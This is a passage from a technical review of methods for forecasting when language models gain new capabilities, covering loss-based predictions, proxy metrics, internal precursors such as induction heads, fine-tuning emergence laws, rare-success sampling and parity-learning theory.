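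Averaging can therefore hide a skill even if loss predicts it. A developer could not spot a rare skill from a dip in the loss curve, but could know at what loss to expect it if an earlier model had gained it there. The prediction is imprecise, though. In the quantization model, the loss above its floor is proportional to n^(−α), where n is the number of skills learned, so a small percentage error in that loss produces a percentage error in n about 1/α times as large. With the α of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured on Pythia, a 1% error shifts n by about 12%.

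Real models may not all learn in the same order. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Liu and others in which models with nearly identical losses performed quite differently. Du and colleagues reply that the models in that study had received further training on each task, and that its theory applies only to models close to the lowest possible loss. They think most large language models are far from that point.

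### It depends on the data

Du and colleagues used a single body of training text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, varied the text and many other things, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. For each training setup, they compared the loss on general text with the task loss, measured on the right answers to common tests. The two followed a simple curve:

task loss = K · (L − E)^κ + E′

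Here L is the loss on general text, E and E′ are the lowest values the two losses can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the model's size, the length of text it reads at once or the optimizer settings hardly moved the curve, and changing the tokenizer usually made only a small difference. Even replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention, had little effect, but changing the training text moved the curve a lot.

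The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after training on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu, The Pile and C4 are public collections of text.

| Training text | Design | Average loss on general text | Average task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
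| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The two designs differ by at most 0.16 in task loss when trained on the same text. Models trained on different text can have nearly equal loss on general text but very different task losses. The two Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 differ by only 0.02 on general text but by 0.87 on the tasks. The models trained on The Pile have the lowest loss on general text but do much worse on the tasks than those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

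The match is looser for individual tests. The Mamba and Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu both have a loss of 2.90 on that collection, but their task losses on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, are 5.27 and 5.73. An average over several tests can hide a difference this large, much as an average over tokens hides a rare skill.

Task loss can also follow the curve closely while accuracy never rises above chance. This happened with Mamba on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues take this as a strength of their method, because it works even where accuracy is uninformative. But the curve alone is not enough to predict when a model will start answering correctly.

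Lourie, Cho and colleagues base their assumption that equal losses mean equal capabilities on this work. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is the exponential of the loss) and say that it holds "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance". That qualification matters for safety because the correspondence would let a developer infer that a new model can do what an earlier model with the same loss could do, but not what capabilities will appear at a loss that no model has yet reached.

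When developers change their training data between generations, they can compare the models' losses by measuring them all on one shared validation text, but Lourie, Hu and Cho found that the choice of text can decide the result. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on another collection, RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both groups followed the same curve of score against loss when the shared text came from C4. When the text was code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to score much higher than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching the shared text reversed which training set looked better. Changing the text didn't affect the test scores, but it changed which models appeared to have equal losses, because models trained on different data are good at predicting different kinds of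 text.

### How often the relationship is predictable

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) report one of the most optimistic results in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text, and fitted a power law relating perplexity to the error rate averaged over many tasks. With it, they predicted the average error of two larger runs from experiments that used 20 times less compute, and they could predict the loss itself using 300 times less.

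Averaging over tasks makes this forecast easier. If a model's score on one of 20 tasks jumps by 40 points, the average rises by only 2. Lourie, Hu and Cho took their 46 tasks from this study, and the 18 predictable ones (39%) are the first of their six categories:

| Category | What happens to the score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | Follows a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss |
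| Noisy | Improves overall, with large fluctuations |
| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction |
| Inverse | Gets worse |
| Trendless | Shows no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | Stays flat, then rises suddenly |

Equal losses could mean equal skills even if scores stay flat and then jump as loss falls, because two models could make the jump at the same loss. But a developer who has seen only the flat part of the curve cannot tell how it will continue.

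Some of the irregularity comes from how the experiments were run rather than from the skills. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that also appeared in a second study with similar training data. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study and improved cleanly in the other, which used a different number of answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, showed no trend in the second study, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% figure therefore describes current practice, as Lourie, Hu and Cho note, and better measurements might raise it. These differences also mean that a clean curve in one laboratory's experiments may not appear in another's.

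In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) used five model families and 12 tests to find the source of a further problem with multiple-choice tests. Accuracy is calculated from the loss on the right answer in several steps, each of which weakens the statistical relationship with scale. This happens mainly because the score depends on how the right answer compares with a few specific wrong ones.

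Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 3%, with the rest going to text outside the listed options. A larger model gives them 10% and 15%. The loss on the right answer has fallen from 3.9 to 2.3 nats, but the model still chooses the wrong one. If the wrong answer had risen only to 9%, the model would have chosen correctly with the same loss on the right answer. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers change together as compute increases, and they are hopeful that such forecasts are possible.

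Their finding complicates the 2023 paper's advice to use smoother scores. The loss on the right answer is smooth and easier to forecast, but it leaves out part of what determines whether the model answers correctly.

### Attempts to repair the forecast

Researchers have tried to keep the information that averaging throws away. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, give each token in a validation text a weight that reflects how much it reveals about a particular skill. In a reasoning problem, for example, the tokens that state a conclusion get more weight than those that repeat the question. The weighted loss is

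C = −(1/N) Σ wᵢ ln p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

where wᵢ is the weight of token i and N is the number of characters. A small network learns the weights by trial and error. It proposes weights, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve from C to the test scores of known models, and the network then adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

Using a text of only 550 examples, Ge and colleagues fitted the weights mainly to smaller models and then predicted the scores of larger ones. They report squared errors, whose square roots give a typical error in percentage points:

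| Test | Weighted loss | Plain average loss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 15 |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 5 | 24 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 27 |
| HellaSwag | 7 | 6 |

The improvement is large on three of these tests, and it holds across model families trained on different data, where the plain loss is a poor predictor. But the method learns which tokens matter from models that already have some of the skill. One of the smallest models in the fit, Qwen1.5 with 1.8 billion parameters, scored 47% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. If every available model scored at chance, the network would have nothing to learn the weights from.

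Hu and colleagues went further and dropped the assumption that the curve has any particular shape. Their forecasting network, NeuNeu, uses the probabilities that a model gives to 256,000 separate tokens, together with its test scores from the first 20% of training, to predict its scores for the rest of the run. Across 66 tests, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves based on the average loss, even though the curves had the advantage of using the true future losses. NeuNeu's ranges were also fairly accurate, as those meant to contain the true score 80% of the time did so 77.6% of the time.

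To find out what the separate tokens contribute, Hu and colleagues also trained one version on only average probabilities and another on only past scores. The version with the averages did worse on eight of the ten main tests than the one with no information about the loss, whereas the separate probabilities improved the forecasts. This is good evidence that the individual tokens contain information about skills that the average discards.

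The test was easier for some skills than the overall figure suggests. On MMLU, predicting the average score of the training models gives an error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for NeuNeu, so there was little change to forecast. If a skill stays at chance for the first fifth of training, its past scores show no trend to continue, so NeuNeu would have to predict the improvement from the token probabilities alone.

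Other forecasters predict how sets of training data will rank instead of when a skill will appear. "Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics" describes DataDecide, a project that compared 25 collections of training text. Scores based on probabilities could predict how the collections would rank for a model with a billion parameters, using 0.01% of that model's compute. Ranking is easier because an error that affects all the candidates equally doesn't change their order. According to the same paper, task loss requires a fixed set of answers and may not track the performance people ultimately care about.

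*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) forecasts the best performance models can attain instead of the average trend. This is closer to what a safety team needs, because the danger comes from the most capable model a given amount of compute can produce. The paper also notes that post-training can raise scores substantially without changing the pretraining compute, so a limit estimated from today's models may be too low once post-training methods improve.

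## Other early signs: internal precursors, fine-tuning and rare successes

Forecasts based on loss or test scores work best once a skill has begun to show in either. Researchers who take the fourth view look for signs elsewhere. Some watch for parts of the network that form before the skill does. Others train a weak model briefly on the task to see how close it is to succeeding, or sample enough answers to catch even very rare successes.

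### A part that forms before the skill

The induction heads that continue repeated text depend on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. Howe tested whether the appearance of this earlier head could serve as an early warning of the copying skill.

The main experiment trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their seeds, on an artificial language with frequent repetition. The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. One alarm went off when a first-layer head's score for attending to the previous token reached 0.10. For comparison, a second alarm went off when the training loss fell below a threshold, which Howe chose in hindsight to make the loss alarm perform as well as possible.

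Across runs, both alarms went off in almost the same order as the skill arrived, with a correlation of 0.977 between the two times. But the internal alarm gave a median warning of 975 steps, and the loss alarm only 50. The loss alarm was in effect detecting the skill as it arrived, and in at least one run it went off 25 steps too late. Early, partial improvement at copying had almost no correlation with when the skill arrived.

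Howe then publicly recorded a forecast, before starting any new runs, that the skill would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The forecast was right for all ten runs of a wider model trained on text with less repetition, and for nine of ten runs on a different artificial language.

To check whether the alarm also goes off when no skill is coming, Howe trained 15 models that could not learn to copy, because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. But in a "trap" language, where attending to the previous token also helps with ordinary prediction, the alarm went off in all ten runs in which copying could not develop.

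Howe fixed the rule by also requiring copying to have improved slightly at the same check. This removed the false alarms and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in the runs where the model learned to copy. However, the revised rule can't trigger an alarm until the skill has begun to affect behaviour, and detecting that requires examples of the skill.

The fixed delay of about 975 steps also depended on the training settings. Halving either the step size or the batch size more than doubled it. The ratio of the alarm step to the step at which the skill appeared stayed roughly constant, with a median of 0.843 and a range of 0.74 to 0.90 across 80 runs. An alarm at step 10,000 would therefore predict the skill at around step 11,900, with Howe's forecast range running from 11,100 to 13,600. Howe noticed the ratio only after seeing the runs, but then tested it on five new runs with a new step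 size, and all five fell within the range. Nobody has explained the ratio, though it must depend partly on the alarm's threshold, since a lower threshold would trigger the alarm earlier.

### Attention to grammar

*Sudden Drops in the Loss*, by Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), describes a similar order of events in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. During training, some of BERT's attention heads abruptly began focusing on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at BLiMP, a test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones.

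To find out whether the skill depended on the structure, Chen and colleagues trained some models with a penalty for attending to grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, these models scored 67% on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 74% for ordinary models. Models rewarded for the same kind of attention also scored 74%, but their loss was much worse, at 2.39 compared with 1.77 for ordinary models. Among ordinary models trained with different seeds, those with a stronger structure did not tend to perform better. So the structure seems to matter for learning grammar, but a developer could not use its strength to estimate how good a model is.

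This change was visible in the loss, which fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps as both the structure and the skill appeared. Examining the attention heads mainly added information about what the model was learning. Barez and colleagues cite work by Zucchet and others that is closer to a case of hidden progress, in which circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before rapid improvement. Baherwani and colleagues link sudden jumps in the Pythia models to when the models learn the attention patterns a task needs. But a pattern gives a warning only if it forms some time before the jump.

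Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all such evidence is retrospective. It can show that a precursor existed, but it is weak evidence that anyone could have used it as a warning. A network contains thousands of quantities that rise at some point in training, and a researcher who knows when the skill appeared can easily find one that rose earlier. Such a search also leaves out the runs in which the same quantity rose and no skill followed. Howe's blind tests avoid both problems, but only for one well-understood skill in very small models.

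### How tightly the loss holds the weights

The local learning coefficient is an internal measurement of how freely the weights can move without making the model worse. Using it does not require a known mechanism.

Suppose a network has two weights, and u and v are small changes to them. If the loss rises by (u + v)², the changes cancel whenever one weight goes up by as much as the other goes down. The settings that raise the loss by less than ε form a narrow strip, whose area is proportional to ε^(1/2). If the loss instead rises by u² + v², no such cancellation is possible, and the settings form a disc with an area proportional to ε. In general, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly as

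V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. It is 1/2 for the strip and 1 for the disc. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the strip to a tenth of its area and the disc to a hundredth. A higher coefficient means that the loss constrains the weights in more directions, which usually indicates a more complex solution.

Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network, so researchers nudge the weights at random many times, with a pull towards low loss, and average how much the loss rises. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compare this to dropping marbles into a valley and recording how high each one comes to rest.

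In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the coefficient in a 3-million-parameter language model. The curve rose and fell, and brief pauses divided training into five stages. Four of these matched recognisable changes in the model. Up to step 900, it learned which tokens tend to follow which. By step 6,500, it had learned common sequences of three or four tokens. Previous-token heads formed next, and then induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The researchers found no notable change in the fifth stage.

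This method can reveal that something has changed without anyone specifying what to look for, but someone then has to work out what the change was. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as learning to use context, to stand out in the curve, so a narrow skill could easily go unnoticed. They also located the stages after training had finished, using a smoothed version of the whole curve. Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a change before it happened.

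The measurement is harder to interpret in larger models. Ji, Wang and Sun studied 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model. They identified the components it uses to match brackets by interfering with them one at a time, then compared each component's importance with the curvature of the loss around its weights, which makes up a large part of the coefficient. Changes in the two had a median correlation of 0.51, but mostly because both followed a trend shared by the whole model. The usual way of nudging the weights also moved them by several times their own size, far enough to change the model's predictions. Restricting the nudges enough to prevent this left almost no information about the model.

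### Training a weak model on the task

A model that fails a task when prompted may still learn it quickly through fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of that task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this to forecast skills from models that still scored close to chance. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, and found that the skill appeared in weaker models than it did without fine-tuning. Using more examples made it appear in even weaker models.

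They describe a model's score by

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pretraining loss, B is roughly the score from guessing and A is how fast the score rises. E is the point of emergence, the loss below which the score begins to improve. With D fine-tuning examples, they found that

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

which they call an emergence law. They fit k, α and C to models fine-tuned on different amounts of data. Then they reduce D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should show the skill without any fine-tuning.

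Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and compared its predictions with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then left out the stronger checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. Forecasts succeeded with 4.3 times less compute than the skill itself required on MMLU, 3.9 times less on the mathematics problems in GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA, a test of grammar, and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA.

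A tolerance of 0.1 nats is large compared with these distances. With the refitted Hoffmann constants, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes over five times the compute. A forecast within the tolerance could therefore be wrong about the compute by more than the length of the warning, although OpenLLaMA's training data would give different constants. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores covered a much larger increase in compute, but only for problems that the smaller models could already solve.

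Snell and colleagues don't know why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change already under way, or it might bring out a skill the model has but doesn't use. Dilution is probably part of the explanation. If few tokens in ordinary text need a skill, pretraining moves the weights towards it slowly, while fine-tuning supplies many relevant examples at once.

If so, fine-tuning might even detect the kind of hidden progress seen with sparse parity. In the simplified network with four hidden positions, accuracy is still 50.0% after three quarters of the training time, but a copy of the network at that point needs only a quarter as much further training as a new one. A developer could track this progress by training copies of successive checkpoints until they solved the puzzle and measuring how the training time falls. This would take a lot of compute for a task that needs billions of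 examples. But if the task made up only a millionth of the pretraining data, training on it alone could still be much faster than waiting for the model to learn it during pretraining.

Snell and colleagues also used the method to forecast a harder skill, solving the programming problems in APPS. Even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model solved only 0.16% of them at the first attempt. They predicted that the skill would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger model to test this on. They also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for AI agents, which have to combine many skills.

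### Sampling until something works

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measure success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect. They sample answers to each question until r of them are correct, where r is usually 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, they estimate the success rate as r/K. They stop after 100,000 attempts even if fewer than r answers are correct.

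Estimates from so few successes are noisy. With a true rate of one in 1,000, the first success has about a 10% chance of coming within 100 attempts, which would make the estimate at least ten times too high. Averaging over many questions reduces the noise but not the upward bias. At the same true rate, the average estimate is about seven times too high with r = 1 and about twice too high with r = 2.

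The researchers could nevertheless detect success rates of around one in 100,000 in small models, and these rates rose steadily with model size. If the loss on the right answer falls as a power of the number of parameters N, the success rate should follow

P(N) = exp(−c / N^α)

where c and α are fitted constants. Using models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, they forecast the results of one with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the true rate was 5.990%. That was the best of four forecasts, and the other three missed by between 2% and 19% of the true rate. Because they increased the training data in proportion to model size, the largest model used only about 2.6 times the compute of the next largest.

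Eight other tasks, in which models had to follow unusual patterns in a prompt, were harder to forecast. On five of them, the success rate rose faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a network may contain several circuits for the same task, and that one which improves quickly with size eventually overtakes the others. If they are right, even very precise measurements of rare successes would not be enough for a reliable forecast, because the early successes would come from a different circuit. The method also doesn't work for tasks that a model can pass by guessing, such as parity.

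A finished model may behave well in a test of 1,000 queries and still do something harmful when users send it millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they measured the probability p that a sampled answer would show the harmful behaviour. They found that as the number of queries n grows, −ln p for the query with the highest p falls roughly as a power of n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect this.

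Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. If each further tenfold increase in queries has the same effect, the forecast is:

| Queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance of the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
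| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. They tried it on several of Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Over all the sample sizes they tried, that figure was 72%, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce a particular sentence or keyword, which is only a rough guide to whether an answer would help anyone do harm.

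These forecasts cover how often one model will do something, not when a later checkpoint will become able to do it. A low probability can also mean that the model has the knowledge but usually refuses. And the method assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, whereas an attacker will change their approach when the first attempts fail.

### Skills that nobody has named

The methods require different kinds of prior knowledge, which largely determines whether they could detect a skill that nobody is looking for.

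| Method | What the developer needs beforehand | Furthest forecast tested |
|---|---|---|
| Known precursor (Howe) | The mechanism, and runs in which the skill cannot form, to measure false alarms | About a sixth of the time to the skill |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | A test and typically several hundred or more examples of the task | 4.3 times the compute |
| Repeated sampling (Hu and colleagues) | An automatic way to recognise success | About 2.6 times the compute |
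| Rare behaviours (Jones and colleagues) | A description of the behaviour and realistic queries | Up to 1,000 times more queries to the same model |
| Local learning coefficient (Hoogland and colleagues) | Nothing about the skill | None |

Fine-tuning and both sampling methods start from a task or behaviour that someone has already described. Developers could apply them to a broad range of tasks and hope that an unexpected skill shows up in a related one, but they can't detect a skill outside that range. A known precursor doesn't reveal which skill will follow, because the same part of a model can serve several purposes, as the previous-token head did in Howe's trap language.

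The local learning coefficient is more promising here because it needs no description of the skill. Barez and colleagues describe work by Wang and others that measured it separately for each attention head in a two-layer toy model. The measurements led to a previously undocumented circuit that recognises common groups of tokens even when other tokens come between them. The researchers still had to study the heads to learn what they did.

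Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes another signal that requires no labels. It uses the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each input. During training, Yang fits a set of clusters to these states. β measures how tight the clusters are, and σ² is the variance of the states along the direction where they vary most. When β × σ² rises above 1, a single central cluster stops being a stable description of the states, and separate groups can begin to form.

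In a grokking experiment with modular arithmetic, this number had passed 1 by step 100, about 8,400 steps before accuracy on new examples began to rise. The delay depended on weight decay, and in the three runs without it, that accuracy never jumped. Yang's signal therefore shows at most that the network could start to form groups, not when a skill will appear or what it will be.

Howe's own attempt at a signal without labels is a reason for caution about such results. In grokking experiments, it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, even on runs Howe had set aside for checking. But on fresh runs it went off when no skill was coming. Howe had changed the training of some networks to shift when they would generalise, and the signal had mostly been detecting those changes.

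## Do real skills resemble the hard problems of the theory?

The clearest cases of progress that the loss does not show come from parity, where a learner gains nothing until it has found every hidden position. Much of the disagreement about hidden skills is about whether real skills share this property. If they do, the task loss can stay flat until a model has learned almost all of a skill. But if half of a skill helps the model predict even a few tokens, the loss will fall as the model learns it.

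### Staircases and leaps

Take a string of n random bits, each +1 or −1, and two targets that depend on the same three of them:

y = x₁x₂x₃

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The learner doesn't know which three bits matter. The product x₁x₂x₃ is their parity. Always answering 0 gives a mean squared error of 1 on the product, and finding only one or two of the bits doesn't lower it. For the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, always answering 0 gives an error of 3, because each term contributes 1. Finding x₁ lowers the error to 2, adding x₁x₂ lowers it to 1, and adding x₁x₂x₃ lowers it to 0.

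The sum has a staircase structure, in which each hard part builds on an easier part already learned. At the start of training, the label correlates with bit 1 by itself, so the gradient picks out that bit. The label doesn't correlate with bit 2 by itself, but it correlates with x₁x₂. Once the network's neurons respond to bit 1, this correlation pushes up the weight on bit 2, and bit 3 follows in the same way. With 100 bits, the network has to find one bit out of about 100 three times, whereas learning the product alone requires finding one set of three out of 161,700.

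*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) proved that a two-layer network can learn the sum, but not the product, from a number of examples proportional to n. The sum is learnable because its terms can be put in an order in which each adds at most one new bit. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ also has such an order, since the first four terms add one bit each and the last adds none. Having such an order is necessary for a target to be learnable from this few examples, and almost always sufficient.

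The same researchers then asked what happens when a step is higher than one bit. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define the leap of a target by putting its terms in the most favourable order and counting how many new bits each term adds. The leap is the largest of these counts. They conjecture that a target with leap L takes about n^(L−1) training steps, with a minimum of about n, if each step uses one fresh example. Ignoring constants, this gives:

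| Target | Leap | Steps for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10 billion |

One extra term halfway up therefore cuts the time for the six-bit parity by a factor of a million.

For strings of bits, the rule remains a conjecture. The proof covers a class of targets on bell-curve inputs, learned by two-layer networks trained one layer at a time. It shows the network learning the terms in sequence only when each leap is larger than the one before. An experiment with 100 bits fits the conjecture well. The target was x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄, whose terms add one, four, four and five new bits. The error plateaued before each leap and dropped as the network learned each term.

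So a staircase removes plateaus only if its steps are small. An observer sees some early drops in the loss but can't tell from them whether another step lies ahead or how large it is.

### Other sources of partial credit

Parity is much easier to learn when the bits are biased. If the bits in the earlier example with six hidden positions are +1 three times out of four, each bit averages 0.5. A guess with five of the six positions right includes one wrong position and misses one true one, and the product of those two bits averages 0.5², or 0.25. The guess therefore agrees with the label 62.5% of the time. Agreement falls to 53% with four positions right and to 50.01% with none right. A nearly correct guess now scores better than a poor one, so the loss has a slope that training can follow.

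Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, proved that even a small random shift in the average of the inputs makes functions of a few hidden bits easy to learn. They conclude that "high-complexity cases are rare". This is encouraging for predicting skills, since no real text consists of fair coin flips. But such results describe how difficulty grows with the length of the string, and a small shift may help little at any given length. If each bit averages 0.1 and six positions are hidden, the label's correlation with a hidden bit is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Detecting that takes about ten billion examples, no fewer than fair coin flips require when n is 100.

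Easy examples provide partial credit in a similar way. If a string has only one bit set, its parity is odd exactly when that bit is one of the hidden ones, so one example is enough to check that bit. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, mixed a small share of strings with few set bits into a dataset of ordinary random strings. When the network saw the easy strings first, it could learn the parity in about n steps. If fewer than one string in n⁴ is easy (one in 100 million for n = 100) and the order is random, learning a parity of six or more bits takes at least about n² steps, because the ordinary strings outweigh the easy ones. The n² bound applies to SGD with extra noise added to the gradients, because nobody yet knows how to prove such bounds for plain SGD.

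Developers usually don't sort a language model's training text by difficulty, so it matters whether easy examples still help when they are mixed with hard ones. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied this for questions that chain facts together. For example, a prompt might include the facts that John is a quarterback and that there is a football game on Sunday, and the question might be which day he plays. The model has to combine those two facts with one it learned in training, that quarterbacks play football. The formal version chains k pairs of lookups among N items. In each pair, the model must learn one lookup in training and can read the other in the prompt.

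If the training data contain only chains of full length, a learner that relies on averages needs either a number of queries or a level of precision that grows exponentially with k, even though about N × k examples would contain enough information. As with parity, an answer that gets most of the chain right is no closer to the correct one. When the data also include chains of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k, a transformer can learn the task from a polynomial number of examples, even if the lengths are mixed together. The network in effect sorts the data by length itself, because until one layer has learned the short chains, it spreads its attention evenly and passes no useful signal to the next layer. The layers therefore learn one after another.

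Wang and colleagues also trained a standard transformer on 100,000 examples, split evenly among chains of length 1, 2 and 4. It learned the length-4 chains, while another transformer trained only on chains of that length did not. The mix in ordinary text may be less favorable, because easier tasks related to a rare skill may also be rare. The result of Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi suggests that a few easy examples scattered among many hard ones might not help much.

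Written intermediate steps change the problem most. If the training text spells out the tree of small parities for 64 bits, the model has to predict all 63 results in the tree. Each result depends on only two earlier tokens and has its own loss, about 0.69 nats when the model guesses. A model that has learned ten of the 63 has a visibly lower loss than one that has learned none.

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proved that a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one token at a time, can learn the parity of an unknown half of the bits in polynomial time if the training data include the intermediate steps of the calculation. The paper extended this result to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, as long as the data include enough of the steps. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently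 with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) showed that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in one gradient update if it receives the correct earlier steps during training.

The steps don't have to be in words. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a model learns the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. After each phase, it adds its own internal result to the input for the next. According to the theoretical analysis, attention then concentrates on the latest result, because combining it with one new bit is the easiest way to predict the next answer. The training data still have to contain the easier questions.

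### Why text may supply the stairs

People learned the skills that appear in text, and they rarely learned them all at once. They started with easier problems and wrote textbooks, exercises and answers for each other. A body of text large enough to contain a difficult skill will therefore usually contain simpler versions of it, and some parts of the skill will also help predict unrelated text.

Related skills can also make a new skill much easier to learn. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) suggests that a model may need only a few examples to learn a programming language with Python-like syntax, because its training data contain so much Python. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) proposes an "implicit curriculum" in pretraining, in which models learn simple tasks no later than the tasks built from them. If this is right, an observer could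 watch for the components of a dangerous skill. But the observer could not tell from the order alone how long the model would take to combine them, or whether the loss would fall in the meantime.

The theorems are also limited as evidence about particular skills. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) points out that hardness results for combined functions typically show only that some function in a large class is hard to learn. They don't show how hard any given function is, including the ones people care about. As exceptions, the paper cites recent proofs that gradient descent has trouble with one fixed function, the parity of all the bits, and a further argument that extends this difficulty to combining facts from a prompt.

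### Why text may leave gaps

Authors leave out steps that their readers can fill in. A textbook may skip three lines of algebra, and an expert may give only a result. In *Chain Of Thought Compression*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated how many examples a simplified transformer needs to learn to bridge such gaps. If a token depends jointly on r of the m tokens before it, and on no smaller group of them, the number grows roughly as m^(2(r−1)). For m = 100, a step that combines two earlier results requires on the order of 10,000 examples. If the text leaves out one level of the calculation and the model must combine four results at once, it requires about a trillion.

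They also measured how closely real questions resemble parities. They estimated how much each group of words in a question reveals about the answer beyond what any smaller group reveals. In a parity, only the full group reveals anything. On commonsense questions, such as those in StrategyQA, most of the information came from small groups. Math problems in GSM8K had stronger links between larger groups and the answer, and these links remained when the data included worked solutions.

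This is one of the few attempts to look for the theory's hard structure in natural questions, but the estimates for larger groups are unreliable. Any given combination of four words occurs in very few questions, so it can seem to predict the answer by coincidence. Li and colleagues also sampled fewer combinations for the larger groups. Even in the mathematics problems, some small groups were correlated with the answers, which would not happen with a true parity. The measurement suggests that multi-step mathematics is closer to parity than everyday reasoning is, but it does not show that any real skill behaves like parity.

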